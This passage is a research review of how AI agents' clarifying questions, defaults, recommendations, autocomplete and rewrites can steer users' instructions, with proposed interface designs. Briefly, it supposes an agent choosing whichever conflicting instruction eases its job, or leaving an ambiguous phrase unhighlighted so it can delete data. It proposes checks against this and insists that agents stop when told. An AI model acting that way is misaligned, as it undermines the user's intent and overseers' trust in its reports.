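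The 27 points are the difference between a default of "yes" and a default of "no". An agent's designer would usually want to compare a default with no default at all, and that effect depends on which option is the default. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an organ donation experiment in which 82% of people agreed to donate when donating was the default, 79% when they had to choose for themselves, and 42% when not donating was the default. More recent research has found smaller and less consistent default effects, according to the article.

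Defaults work partly because accepting them is easy. People may also see the default as what they already have, or as what the designer thinks they should do. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects when people read them as an endorsement. Tagging a default "(Recommended)" makes the endorsement explicit, so the default and the label probably strengthen each other. Most of these studies concern people who at least saw the form, unlike a manager who is away when the agent goes ahead.

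In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested whether telling people about a default weakens its effect. They asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, which sets out the medical care someone wants if they become too ill to decide. For five treatments, such as a ventilator or a feeding tube, the form had either the comfort option (declining the treatment) or the life-prolonging option already ticked. The researchers explained the default to some participants before they filled in the form and to others afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

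| | Chose comfort when comfort was the default | Chose comfort when prolonging life was the default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told about the default | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| Told before choosing | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Told afterwards, then chose again with no default | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

The warning may have weakened the default's effect but didn't remove it. Participants learned from the warning that other people had received the opposite default, so they had little reason to treat theirs as advice. The remaining effect therefore seems to come from something other than endorsement.

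The last row matters most for agents. Those participants knew about the default, had a blank form and could change anything, yet the earlier ticks still influenced their answers. An agent that preselects an option and later asks "Are you sure?" can't recover the answer the user would have given at the start, so it has to get that answer before it shows the default.

Participants also stated a general goal for their care, and between 78% and 82% chose comfort on the first form regardless of the default. People with a settled view seem hard to sway, and that probably includes a manager who already wants the duplicates merged. But this sample was unusually well educated, and Loewenstein and colleagues cite work with real advance directives in which defaults changed even the general goals.

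### When doctors recommend

Doctors' recommendations resemble an agent's sincere advice more closely than advertising does. The doctor usually knows more than the patient and wants to help, but only the patient knows which side effects they would rather live with.

In one experiment, 102 hospital patients with schizophrenia and 101 with multiple sclerosis chose between two hypothetical drugs. The researchers then showed each patient a fictitious recommendation from a doctor for the other drug. About 48% of the patients with schizophrenia and 26% of those with multiple sclerosis switched. Those who switched were less satisfied with their decision than those who kept their first choice.

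All the patients in that experiment had already stated a preference and knew that the advice was the doctor's, so the advice was both separate and labelled. It still led many of them to give up the preference they had stated a few minutes earlier. The researchers deliberately recommended whichever drug the patient had rejected, so the figures measure how patients respond when a doctor disagrees with them, not how often ordinary advice misleads them. A manager also depends less on a coding agent than a hospital patient does on a doctor, and may find its advice easier to refuse.

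A much gentler recommendation can also sway people without their feeling pressured. In *Fostering Patient Choice Awareness and Presenting Treatment Options Neutrally*, Pieterse, Brandes and colleagues (2021) showed 684 people a video of a doctor describing two treatments. In some versions, the doctor added that patients like this one did very well on one of them. On a scale from 0 (the doctor's favourite) to 10 (the alternative), the average preference was 5.3 without this remark and 4.7 with it. Viewers who heard the remark did not report having significantly less room to take part in the decision. A survey asking users whether they felt free to choose could therefore miss a recommendation's influence.

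### The case for giving advice anyway

Even if recommendations are this influential, withholding them has drawbacks. The agent may have read every record in the database, while the manager remembers one batch. If the agent has found that 300 of the old customers have unpaid invoices and thinks archiving them would stop the reminders, it would be strange to offer "archive" without comment. Withholding its view may not make the question neutral either, because the view can still affect which options the agent offers and how it words them, and the manager is less likely to recognize it there.

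People often want advice, too. A study of simulated treatment decisions, *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making*, cites evidence that patients who receive no recommendation can be less satisfied with their decision and less certain about it. It also describes work on prostate cancer in which the doctor's recommendation influenced the treatment more than the patient's preference did. Those recommendations depended mainly on the patient's age and test results rather than the patient's attitudes.

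Reducing a recommendation's influence can make decisions worse. In a hypothetical group of 100 managers, 30 would make a choice they later regret if they got no advice. Good advice prevents 20 of those regrets and causes 4 new ones, leaving 14. With a warning that halved the advice's influence in both directions, it would prevent 10 and cause 2, leaving 22. If the advice were bad, preventing 4 regrets and causing 20, the same warning would reduce the total from 46 to 38. A useful label has to help people tell good advice from bad, and a change in how many people follow the advice doesn't show whether the label does this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot was told to persuade with facts and evidence, so some people who resisted it may have dismissed sound arguments.

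The agent can also give the facts first and its recommendation later. The manager needs to know about the unpaid invoices before answering, because they affect what archiving would do. The agent's advice, "So I'd leave them where they are", can wait until after the answer, because it is a judgement about what matters and the manager has the final say on that.

### Before the answer or after it?

If the agent waits until the user has answered before giving its recommendation, the user still gets the advice, and the agent has a record of what the user wanted without it. It is much less clear whether waiting makes the recommendation less influential.

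One study gives some reason to expect that it would. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four products from Amazon after reading the product description, and again after reading each of two other sources: an AI summary of customer reviews, and the reviews themselves. The summary had more influence when it came before the reviews than after them, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. Negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones, which is consistent with the strong effect of caveats in the book experiment. Participants considered the reviews more helpful and often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. These results suggest that an agent should let users see the facts before it interprets them.

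In a German experiment with 208 psychiatric patients, more patients followed a doctor's recommendation when it came after they had stated a choice than when it came before, which surprised the researchers. The researchers described two fictitious drugs so that most patients would prefer drug B, then had the doctor recommend drug A. Some patients saw the recommendation together with the descriptions. Others chose a drug first, then saw the recommendation and chose again. With roughly 70 patients in each group, 36 picked drug A after early advice and 49 after late advice. Of the 47 patients in the late group who had first chosen drug B, 27 changed their minds.

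The researchers could only speculate about the cause. Late advice was the last thing patients read, and the procedure may have given the doctor more authority. A recommendation that arrives after an answer can also look like a correction, even though the researchers had written this one in advance. If that explanation is right, it would also apply to agents. A manager who picks "merge" and then reads "I recommend archiving" may think the agent has found a problem with merging.

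Experts also shift towards a recommendation after committing to their own answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made an estimate, saw an AI system's estimate and then gave a final one. They weighted their own first estimate only slightly more than the AI's, so someone who started at 40 and saw 60 would typically end near 50. They moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not this made them more accurate, and the pull seemed to grow under time pressure. Managers choosing between keeping and deleting records can't settle halfway, so the same pull would reverse some managers' answers and leave others unchanged.

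The best argument for waiting may be that advice discourages people from admitting that they are unsure. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), with no money at stake, people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying people for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%, although it did make them more willing to override the advice. If those results carry over to clarifying questions, an agent that opens with its recommendation will rarely hear "I'm not sure", even when the manager hasn't decided. An agent that waits can find out that the manager is unsure, then offer advice that the manager clearly wants.

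Taken together, these results support a procedure along the following lines, though its value for clarifying questions is untested.

1. The agent writes its recommendation and a reason, and the interface locks the text.
2. The user sees the options and the relevant facts, with nothing selected, and answers. The software saves the answer.
3. The interface shows the recommendation, with a note that the agent wrote it before the user answered.
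4. The user keeps or changes the answer. If the user does nothing, the first answer stands.

Locking the text stops the agent from agreeing with whatever the user picked, and the note should make the agent's advice look less like a correction. The last step matters because a user who has answered once may not expect a second question, and the agent should not get to decide just because the user doesn't reply. If the recommendation matches the user's answer, the interface can skip the last two steps.

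Saving the user's first answer also lets a developer see the agent's influence. If 40 managers in 100 choose archiving at first and another 20 switch to it after reading the recommendation, the advice has changed the choice of a third of those who wanted something else. With a combined question, the developer would see only the total who chose archiving. To find out whether the 20 were right to switch, the developer would still have to show them the finished work and ask. For a single user, the record matters most when the user follows the advice and switches from a reversible option to an irreversible one. The interface could then show both answers side by side and ask for a reason before the agent deletes anything.

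### What the label is for

The label is still useful. A manager who can see that "archive them" is the agent's recommendation, and not a company rule or a technical necessity, can ask what it is based on, point out that the agent has overlooked the duplicates, or turn recommendations off. A colleague who reads the log later can see what advice the manager received, and an auditor can check whether the agent keeps recommending whatever is quickest to finish. All of this is much harder when the agent's preference is unlabelled and only implied by the wording of the options.

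Those are good reasons to label every recommendation, but they don't show that a label makes users' answers more independent. The experiments also don't show that users who read a label can tell when to ignore the advice. A developer who wants to reduce the agent's pull has better grounds for removing the default and requiring even-handed descriptions than for relying on a label. Saving the user's answer before the agent gives its view lets the developer measure the pull, though it may not reduce it at all.

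## Should users write the interpretation themselves?

In the three designs so far, the user ends up choosing among options that the agent has worded. In a fourth design, the agent points out which words are ambiguous, the user rewrites them, and the user's text becomes the instruction. Here is how that might work with the customer records.

1. The manager types, "Clean up the old customer records."
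2. The interface highlights "clean up" and adds a note: "This can be read in more than one way."
3. The manager rewrites the request: "Merge the duplicate customers from the old system and correct their addresses. Don't remove anyone."
4. The agent checks the new text and highlights "merge", because some copies have different phone numbers. The manager adds, "If the phone numbers differ, keep both."
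5. When the agent has nothing left to highlight, the manager confirms the text and the interface saves it as the instruction.

An agent that asked an open question only at the start would have offered options for the phone numbers in step 4. Here the manager has to think of "keep both" unaided, which takes more effort but means the instruction is entirely in the manager's own words.

Many systems that ask questions still write the instruction themselves. In an experiment from *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), people looked at a picture and answered up to 15 questions so that an image generator could recreate it. The assistant turned their answers into a description but never showed it to them, so they couldn't correct mistakes in it before the new picture appeared.

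### What the agent says about a phrase

*Botender* (2025) describes a system that helps online communities write instructions for their bots. The system prompts a language model to quote the ambiguous phrase and explain the problem in one or two sentences. It also prompts the model to skip trivial cases and focus on those where people might disagree about what the bot should do.

A coding agent could do the same, but its explanation might bring the agent's own options back in.

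| Note on "clean up" | What the manager learns |
|---|---|
| "This can be read in more than one way." | There is a problem somewhere |
| "This doesn't say what should happen to the records." | What is missing |
| "This could mean deleting the records or archiving them." | Two possible answers, both wrong |

The third note is a closed question without the buttons. The first is the most neutral, but the phrase was clear to the person who wrote it, so some managers won't see what is wrong with it. The second is probably best for most requests.

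The agent also decides which phrases to highlight. If it highlights "old" but not "clean up", the manager will specify an age and leave the agent to decide what cleaning up means. Even an agent with no preferred answer may highlight the wrong phrases. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026) presents a tool that flags ambiguous statements before it writes analysis code. In one test, the researchers ran each model ten times, with up to three flags per run, and judged by hand whether the flags were useful, partly useful or off-target. The results varied by model, but the researchers treat them as descriptive because they didn't fully control how much computing each model used.

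### Free text compared with options

The closest experiments test only parts of this design. In *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours*, Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues (2025) studied how clients tell designers what they want. They interviewed 11 designers from 10 companies, then built a tool that asks a client 17 questions before the first meeting. Fifty people played clients who needed a new visual identity, such as a logo and colours.

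Each person used one of four versions. Two took answers as free text, and two mostly offered options but still allowed free text. One of each kind was an ordinary form, and the other was a chat run by a language model, GPT-4o mini. In the chat with options, the model wrote the options to suit the client's earlier answers.

Participants rated the tool on a standard questionnaire whose scales run from −3 to +3. Its dependability scale covers how predictable the tool feels and how much in control users feel. Dependability was 0.642 points lower with AI than without it, and 0.504 points lower with options than with free text. The two differences add up, so the plain free-text form scored about 1.15 points higher than the AI-written options. The AI versions also scored 0.631 points lower for efficiency. The ratings were still positive overall, and participants felt about equally well prepared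 with every version.

A researcher also scored each answer's clarity from 0 to 2, without knowing which version it came from. The differences Paludan and colleagues report imply the following gains over free text without AI.

| | Free text | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0 | +0.06 |
| With AI | +0.21 | +0.57 |

Options therefore made answers noticeably clearer only when a language model wrote the options. But an answer got the top score for clarity if it was in complete sentences without significant grammatical errors. Language models reliably write such sentences, so a client who picked a model-written option would score well whether or not it was what they meant. This probably also explains why answers in the versions with options were 63 characters longer on average. The clarity scores are weak evidence that designers would have understood the clients better.

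The participants' comments help explain the lower ratings for dependability. One person who used the AI-written options found the tool "a bit too closed and mechanical" when the options didn't fit. This person liked the button for answering in their own words but wanted the text field open from the start. Others complained that the chat was slow or that they couldn't go back and correct an earlier answer. A back button would fix that last problem without changing who words the answers, so the low ratings aren't all evidence against AI wording. Free text had a drawback too, as one person wasn't sure how much freedom the questions allowed.

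Seven of the companies later commented on the tool. An industrial designer said that clients who pick a single word for their brand should be able to explain what they mean, or the designer has to do too much interpreting. A graphic designer wanted to read the client's raw answers before the AI's interpretation so that it wouldn't influence them. Another would trust the interpretation once the client had approved it. The designers also wanted questions that suit each project and a way for clients to say at the start how much time they want to spend. Some worried that clients would accept the AI's suggestions uncritically, although Paludan and colleagues note that designers have their own jobs to protect. The researchers recommend a form instead of a chat, where clients can always answer in free text and revise their answers.

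The participants weren't really commissioning a design, and nobody made one for them. So the experiment measured how the four versions felt to use, but not which one best conveyed what a client wanted.

### Questions that help people write

A user who has to write the whole instruction may not know where to begin. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Agarwal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guided questions would help. Twelve people each used an AI model to build two small web pages, a guide to alien planets and an encyclopedia of fantasy creatures. For one page they typed prompts freely. For the other they described the project in a few sentences and then answered questions about where people would use the page, its tone, its main actions, what should stand out and what to avoid. Each question had options and a text box.

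On average, participants spent 15.58 minutes longer on the guided version and typed 24.25 fewer words when revising their prompts afterwards. The researchers interpret the shorter revisions as a sign that the first prompt was better. That may be right, but participants might also have had less patience for revisions after answering questions for a long time. They rated how well the page matched their intentions almost identically for the two versions, with a difference of 0.08 points on a five-point scale. With only 12 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

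Ten of the 12 said the questions made them think more about what they wanted, and eight preferred the guided version. Four felt it limited their creativity. One said that "the bounds for what the website would look like are framed by the questions."

As with the picture descriptions, the software compiled the final prompt from people's answers. A version closer to this section's design would show only the topics, without the options, and let users write under each one. Asking what to avoid seems especially useful for agents. If every request form ended with "Is there anything that must not happen?", many managers would mention deletion. Because the wording would be fixed, the agent couldn't rephrase the question to steer users toward a preferred answer.

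### How suggestions get into people's own words

Even when users type an answer themselves, the ideas in it may not be theirs. Many programs now suggest how a sentence might continue, and those suggestions can change what people write. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The rest saw grey text extending their sentence whenever they paused, and could accept it word by word. This text came from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly set to favor one answer, either that social media is good or that it is bad.

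People who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote unaided to argue for the side it favoured. They wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% wholly from the assistant, so they weren't simply accepting everything to finish quickly. The effect was still present among people who took four to six minutes, though about half as large as among those who finished in under 160 seconds.

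The assistant also seems to have changed what people thought. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. Few people noticed the slant. Of those who probably agreed with the assistant already, 10% said its suggestions weren't balanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022) describes the same pattern in a study of film reviews, where writers whose opinion matched the system's bias recognized it only when the researchers told them.

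Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues followed this up in 2026 with two experiments on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people took part, and those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. Even people who accepted none of the suggested text shifted. This group was self-selected, but in the 2023 experiment people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing probably started further from the AI's view than average, which makes it harder to dismiss their shift as a result of self-selection.

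The researchers warned some people about the AI's bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards, but neither helped. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Naaman as saying that "nothing helped". Labels on recommendations had similarly disappointing results, though the warnings might have been expected to do better because they told people outright that the AI was biased.

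Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that autocomplete also shifted opinions more than ready-written arguments did. One explanation is that people who write an argument themselves come to believe it. That can't fully account for the shift in people who accepted none of the suggested text, so reading a suggestion mid-sentence must also have some effect. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible reason. Its researchers watched people write with an opinionated assistant and concluded that suggestions anchored their thoughts as they decided what to say next. When people then put a suggestion into their own words, the AI's framing of the subject became part of their own reasoning. The researchers caution that their study doesn't establish cause and effect.

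This could make an agent's log misleading. If a manager reads the agent's suggestion "archive everyone inactive for two years" in grey and then types "put the inactive ones in the archive", the manager has put the agent's idea in their own words.

These results all concern opinions, and the researchers made most of the assistants argue for one side. An agent's suggestions, by contrast, would lean towards its best guess about the task, which is often right. The results probably carry over best to matters the manager has no settled view on, such as the conflicting phone numbers. A developer could check this by choosing the suggested reading at random, as the shopping experiment did with sponsored products.

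### Keep the answer box empty

The evidence supports keeping the answer box free of the agent's text until the user has submitted a first version. That excludes a draft for the user to edit, grey text that completes a sentence, and an example such as "e.g. delete customers inactive since 2020". Making suggestions optional isn't enough, because people who declined them all were still influenced.

Some coding agents already put suggestions in the box where users type. Qwen Code's *Followup Suggestions* explains that after the agent finishes a response, it predicts what the user will type next and shows this as dimmed text, which the user can accept by pressing Tab. After a bug fix, it might suggest "run the tests". This saves time and seems harmless when the agent has finished a response, but if it did the same while waiting for the answer to a clarifying question, it would be answering its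 own question for the user.

The interface should enforce the rule, since suggestions can change when a developer updates the model. *Bowling with ChatGPT* found that more users went along with ChatGPT's follow-up suggestions as it made more of them, and warned that users may not notice such updates. The rule can't stop a phone's keyboard from suggesting words, but those suggestions don't depend on which reading the agent favours, so they shouldn't push answers towards it. Correcting spelling is also fine, provided the program doesn't swap one word for another.

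Removing suggestions altogether would be a loss. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) studied suggestions for people writing prompts. In that study, 24 participants appreciated the suggestions, often because they felt stuck, and only four found them distracting. A reasonable compromise is a help button that becomes available after the user has written a first version. A labeled suggestion would appear beside the box, and the log would keep it with the user's text from before and after. Naaman works in this order, writing down his own thoughts before turning to AI. Nobody has shown that a first draft protects people from later suggestions, and research on witnesses who gave an early account is mixed. But the draft does record what the user wrote without help.

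### Should the agent tidy the text?

Once the user has written something, the agent could offer to improve it, but its edits may change what the user meant. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues had three language models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, using a human expert's feedback. The models changed the essays much more than the students had when revising them with the same feedback, and pushed them in a common direction. This happened even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. The main measure compares numerical representations of the texts, which also reflect style, so it may overstate how much the meaning changed. But some edits did change the meaning. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars, and a grammar edit removed "perhaps". In an instruction,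 losing a word like that could turn a tentative wish into an order.

Other evidence favours AI rewriting. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues, 2026), 26 users of programming software each wrote five requirements for a new program of that kind, and GPT-4o rewrote them. The participants generally rated the rewrites as clearer and closer to their intentions than their own versions. In 43% of cases they said the rewrite added something important they hadn't mentioned, and they found factual or logical errors in only 5%.

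People may have wanted those additions all along and forgotten to write them, or wanted them only after reading them. The study can't show which, because nobody recorded everything participants wanted beforehand. Participants also knew an AI had produced the rewrites, and may have been comparing a hurried draft with a polished one. They mentioned a loss of meaning or focus nine times in their comments, although 20 of the 26 reported no lost details.

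The two studies are reasonably consistent if models both notice real gaps and introduce their own preferences. So an agent can point out a gap and let the user fill it. If it proposes new wording, the interface should show each change separately, keep the original, and default to it if the user doesn't respond. The agent may also restate the instruction to check its understanding, but the restatement is again in the agent's own words, and users might approve it without reading it closely.

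### What users leave out

One objection is that people don't write down what they take for granted. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study in which people had a complete instruction in front of them and had to pass it on through a chat. They conveyed all of it only 34% of the time. The manager might never mention that unpaid invoices must stay attached to the right customer, because any colleague would know that.

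Agents can fill in some of these gaps. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi et al., 2025) found that language models met 41.1% of unstated requirements by default. But prompts that left requirements out were twice as likely to produce worse results after a change of model or wording. Writing down every requirement didn't consistently help, because requirements can conflict and the models couldn't follow them all. Newer models may handle long instructions better, but a manager shouldn't have to write detailed instructions for a simple task like merging duplicates.

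Highlighting helps with ambiguous words, but there is no word to highlight when the user has left something out. In that case, the agent can add a note at the end of the text, such as "Nothing here covers customers with unpaid invoices." This draws attention to a topic the agent chose, though it doesn't suggest an answer.

Some preferences are hard to put into words. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), people set up filters for social media comments by writing rules, writing prompts or labelling examples. They tended to trust the software to infer their preferences from the labels more than they trusted themselves to describe them. Most found it mentally demanding to keep refining rules or prompts, and GATE also measured this demand for user-written prompts. A manager who can't define a duplicate could paste in a few pairs of records and say which ones match.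 The examples would still come from the manager, as long as the agent didn't select them.

### When a later choice contradicts the text

Suppose the manager has written "Don't remove anyone", and the agent later asks permission to delete 40 test accounts. If the manager approves, the log contains two conflicting instructions. The agent could argue for either one, and might choose whichever makes its job easier.

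There is little direct evidence on how often this happens, but the interface can show the two side by side, as it would with a saved open answer. The manager then rewrites the sentence, perhaps to "Don't remove any real customers." Until then, the agent leaves the accounts alone, since it can delete them later. This only works if people can easily revise what they wrote, an option some of Paludan's participants missed.

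However, the agent must not use the text as a reason to resist correction. If the manager types "stop", a corrigible agent stops at once, whatever the saved instruction says. The manager should have to amend the text only when asking for something riskier than it allows.

### The agent still has to interpret the text

Even a carefully written instruction needs interpreting. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) observes that language models often settle on one reading of an ambiguous request without telling the user. An agent that does this won't highlight the ambiguous phrase, because it hasn't noticed a second reading. So the agent still has some influence even when the user writes the text.

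Saparina and Lapata trained models to list several readings of a request and answer each one. They tested this on answering questions and on translating everyday language into formal queries, not on long tasks. An agent could use the same method privately to work out what each reading would do to the database, and highlight a phrase only if the results differed. A second model that doesn't know the agent's plan could do the highlighting, so that an agent planning to delete data couldn't leave "clean up" unhighlighted. Neither idea is a proven safeguard, and two models with similar training may overlook the same reading.

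The user's own words make some misreadings easier to prove. If the agent deletes a customer after the manager wrote "Don't remove anyone", a colleague reading the log can see that the agent got it wrong. If the manager had picked an option labelled "Tidy up (Recommended)", the colleague would have to work out what the agent meant by "tidy" and whether the manager could have known.

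## What if the user does not yet know what they want?

All four designs protect what the user wanted before the agent offered anything. But on some points, such as the conflicting phone numbers, the manager had no earlier preference to protect and may not form one until the agent shows some options.

This objection applies to every design. The manager may leave an open question blank or type the first thing that comes to mind. Shuffling the options stops any one of them from always benefiting from being listed first, but someone with no view is probably the most likely to pick whichever comes first. If the manager guesses, an answer saved before the agent gives its recommendation is little evidence of what they want. And a manager who hasn't decided what to do can't rewrite an ambiguous phrase to make their intention clear.

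### Preferences that people build as they answer

Psychologists have long doubted that people have a complete set of preferences. In his 1995 review *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the view that preferences don't exist until people are asked for them, at least for choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs or surgical treatments. In *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) argue that shoppers often work out a preference as they go because they can process only so much information. According to the cover of Lichtenstein and Slovic's book, also called *The Construction of Preference*, people sometimes form preferences from whatever cues are available, even misleading ones.

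Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated the effect in a Las Vegas casino. They offered people a bet that would probably win 12 chips and another that would probably lose but might win 79. People chose the two about equally often, yet 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher selling price on the riskier one. Two neutral questions can therefore produce opposite answers, with no obvious way to tell which is the true one. After years of trying, economists made these reversals disappear in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent. A manager who cleans up records every week gets some of that practice, unlike one who does it once in five years.

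People who struggle to answer may still have a preference. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared written prompts with choices as ways for people to tell an AI what they prefer. As few as two choices predicted people's preferences as well as a written prompt did, largely because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. The manager may also recognize a duplicate on sight without being able to define one. Examples would then reveal a preference the manager already had, but the agent can't tell from a blank text box whether the manager has one.

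### Questions, examples and explanations

Irena Saracay, Ludwig Schmidt and Carlos Guestrin examined this problem in *Beyond expert users*, the June 2026 paper with the sweater shoppers. They use three categories from economics to sort a product's features by what a person needs before forming a preference about them.

| Kind of feature | What the user needs | Example from the customer records |
|---|---|---|
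| Search | A question | Should the agent remove anyone? |
| Experience | Examples | How alike must two records be to count as one customer? |
| Credence | An explanation | Should old customer numbers keep working after a merge? |

The manager can answer the first question straight away and the second after seeing a few pairs of records. The third makes little sense to anyone who doesn't know that each invoice is linked to its customer by number.

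In the study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent and answered questions about ten features, including price, material and neckline. They could answer in their own words, say they didn't care, or say they weren't sure and ask for either examples or an explanation. All 25 asked for help at least once, 11 of them for both kinds and 14 for only one. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. The help people needed also varied from person to person, and gender was the only feature everyone treated the same way.

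The first result is fairly convincing despite the small sample, because a few people are enough to show that some users can't answer every question. The other two are weaker. Saracay and colleagues counted any text in the answer box as a preference, had no comparison group that simply got the question a second time, and didn't test whether different examples would have led to different answers. If someone sees three wool sweaters and one cotton sweater and then types "wool", that counts as a success whether the examples revealed a taste for wool or created it. The participants, mostly under 30 and recruited by word of mouth, weren't buying anything, so they had little reason to resist a suggestion.

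### A benchmark with fixed preferences

The same researchers built CoShop, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, and the agent succeeds if that item is the target the researchers set in advance. At the start, the shopper is aware of only a few of its preferences. It becomes aware of another when the agent gives the right kind of help, which may be a question, an example or an explanation.

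The five models tested did badly. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received all the preferences at the start, it found the target 94.3% of the time. When it had to draw them out in conversation, the shopper ended up with the target only 27.6% of the time. No model exceeded 56% on any of the three catalogues, which covered clothes, films and books. All the models asked questions and showed examples, but none volunteered explanations, so they never uncovered the preferences that required one. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm things the shopper had already made clear. Newer models may do better, but the results suggest that these models were much better at finding the right item than at helping someone work out what they wanted.

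The benchmark can't show whether an agent steers people, because of how it defines a preference. Each shopper has a target item *x*\*, and for any feature *f* the shopper's preference is

φ_*f*(*x*\*)

which means the value that the target has on that feature. If the target is a cotton sweater, a shopper who has never thought about material can only discover a preference for cotton, even if the agent shows nothing but wool and praises it. The agent can reveal a preference or leave it hidden, but can't change it.

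An agent could still steer a shopper by leaving something out. If it never mentions material, the shopper could end up with a wool sweater, which CoShop would count as a wrong answer. But a real user may have no target, and then there is no right answer to check the preference against. Saracay and colleagues suggest training agents with simulated users like CoShop's. That would probably teach agents to give more examples and explanations, which many users need, but it wouldn't teach them to avoid implanting a preference.

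### Training an assistant to uncover wishes

Kim, Lee and colleagues had already trained assistants on a similar simulation in *DISCOVERLLM* (February 2026), using writing and drawing tasks. Each simulated user has a tree of wishes that runs from broad to specific. A user who wants a poem about an animal may discover that they want it to be about a pet, and then about a cat. Until the assistant asks about cats or shows one, this user can only say something vague like "maybe another type of pet?" The assistant earns one point for each wish it uncovers and loses up to one point for a long reply.

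Kim and colleagues fix the tree of wishes before the conversation starts, so the assistant can uncover a wish but not create one, much as Armstrong and colleagues require for uninfluenceable learning. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may begin with no direction at all, "giving the assistant greater influence over what intents form", and that their model only partly reproduces this. Nobody can see such a tree for a real user, so a developer who rewarded an assistant for every new wish the user expressed would reward it as much for creating wishes as for uncovering them.

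They also asked 75 people to write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three assistants. Of those who used the trained assistant, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the same model without the training and 72% for the untrained model with a prompt to help users explore. If the groups were of equal size, the trained assistant led by one person and three people, respectively. Some participants said the trained assistant "knew my needs" or had anticipated what they were thinking. People might well say this whether the assistant had uncovered their wishes or they had mistaken its suggestions for their own.

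Kim and colleagues found that people genuinely reversed an earlier preference in only four of the 75 conversations. This supports their assumption that wishes mostly accumulate, but it is little evidence of whether people were steered, because a person who adopts a suggestion about something they had never considered has no earlier preference to reverse.

### Who wrote each part of the instruction?

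*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran et al., 2026) reviews 198 papers on interactive AI systems and classifies how each system deals with what its user wants. It gives three reasons a detail can be missing from a request: any reasonable choice would do, the user has an answer in mind but hasn't given it, or the user hasn't formed an answer yet. The manager's request has missing details of all three kinds. The name of the backup file doesn't matter, so a good agent would choose it. The manager wants duplicate records merged but hasn't said so, so the agent would ask about them. The manager hasn't yet formed a rule for conflicting phone numbers, so the agent would show some possible rules.

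The agent has to judge which reason applies, and may steer the user in doing so. If it treats an unspoken wish as an unformed one, it will offer its own ideas to someone who already had a better one. Asking an open question first is a good safeguard, even though some users can't answer it. If the manager replies "merge them", they already had a wish. If the reply is "I'm not sure, what are the choices?", the agent has a reason to show some, and the log records that the manager asked.

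Ram and colleagues also classify systems by who determines the intent they act on: the user, the system, or both. "Both" was the most common. In one frequent pattern, the system generates options and the user picks one. The researchers say that in these cases "a different candidate set would have produced a different intent." The categories are based on how the papers describe the systems, so they show what designers built but don't measure how much any user's wishes changed.

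A single label for the whole instruction would hide a lot. The manager's final instruction might have these parts:

| Part of the instruction | Who introduced the idea | How it became part of the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Merge the duplicates | Manager | Typed before seeing any options |
| List conflicting phone numbers for checking | Agent | The manager picked it from three options |
| List conflicting addresses too | Manager, prompted by the agent's option | Typed after seeing the options |
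| Keep the old customer numbers working | Agent | The manager agreed after an explanation |
| Save the backup as a spreadsheet | Agent | The agent decided without asking |

The third row is the hardest to classify. The manager thought of it and typed it, but probably wouldn't have without seeing the agent's option for phone numbers. A record can at least preserve the order of events, so nobody has to settle whose idea it was.

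Ram and colleagues say that systems rarely keep such a record. The one exception they name is CoExploreDS, a design tool that marks whether the person or the system wrote each part. They also warn of "induced" intents, where people come to believe that a system's suggestion was their own idea.

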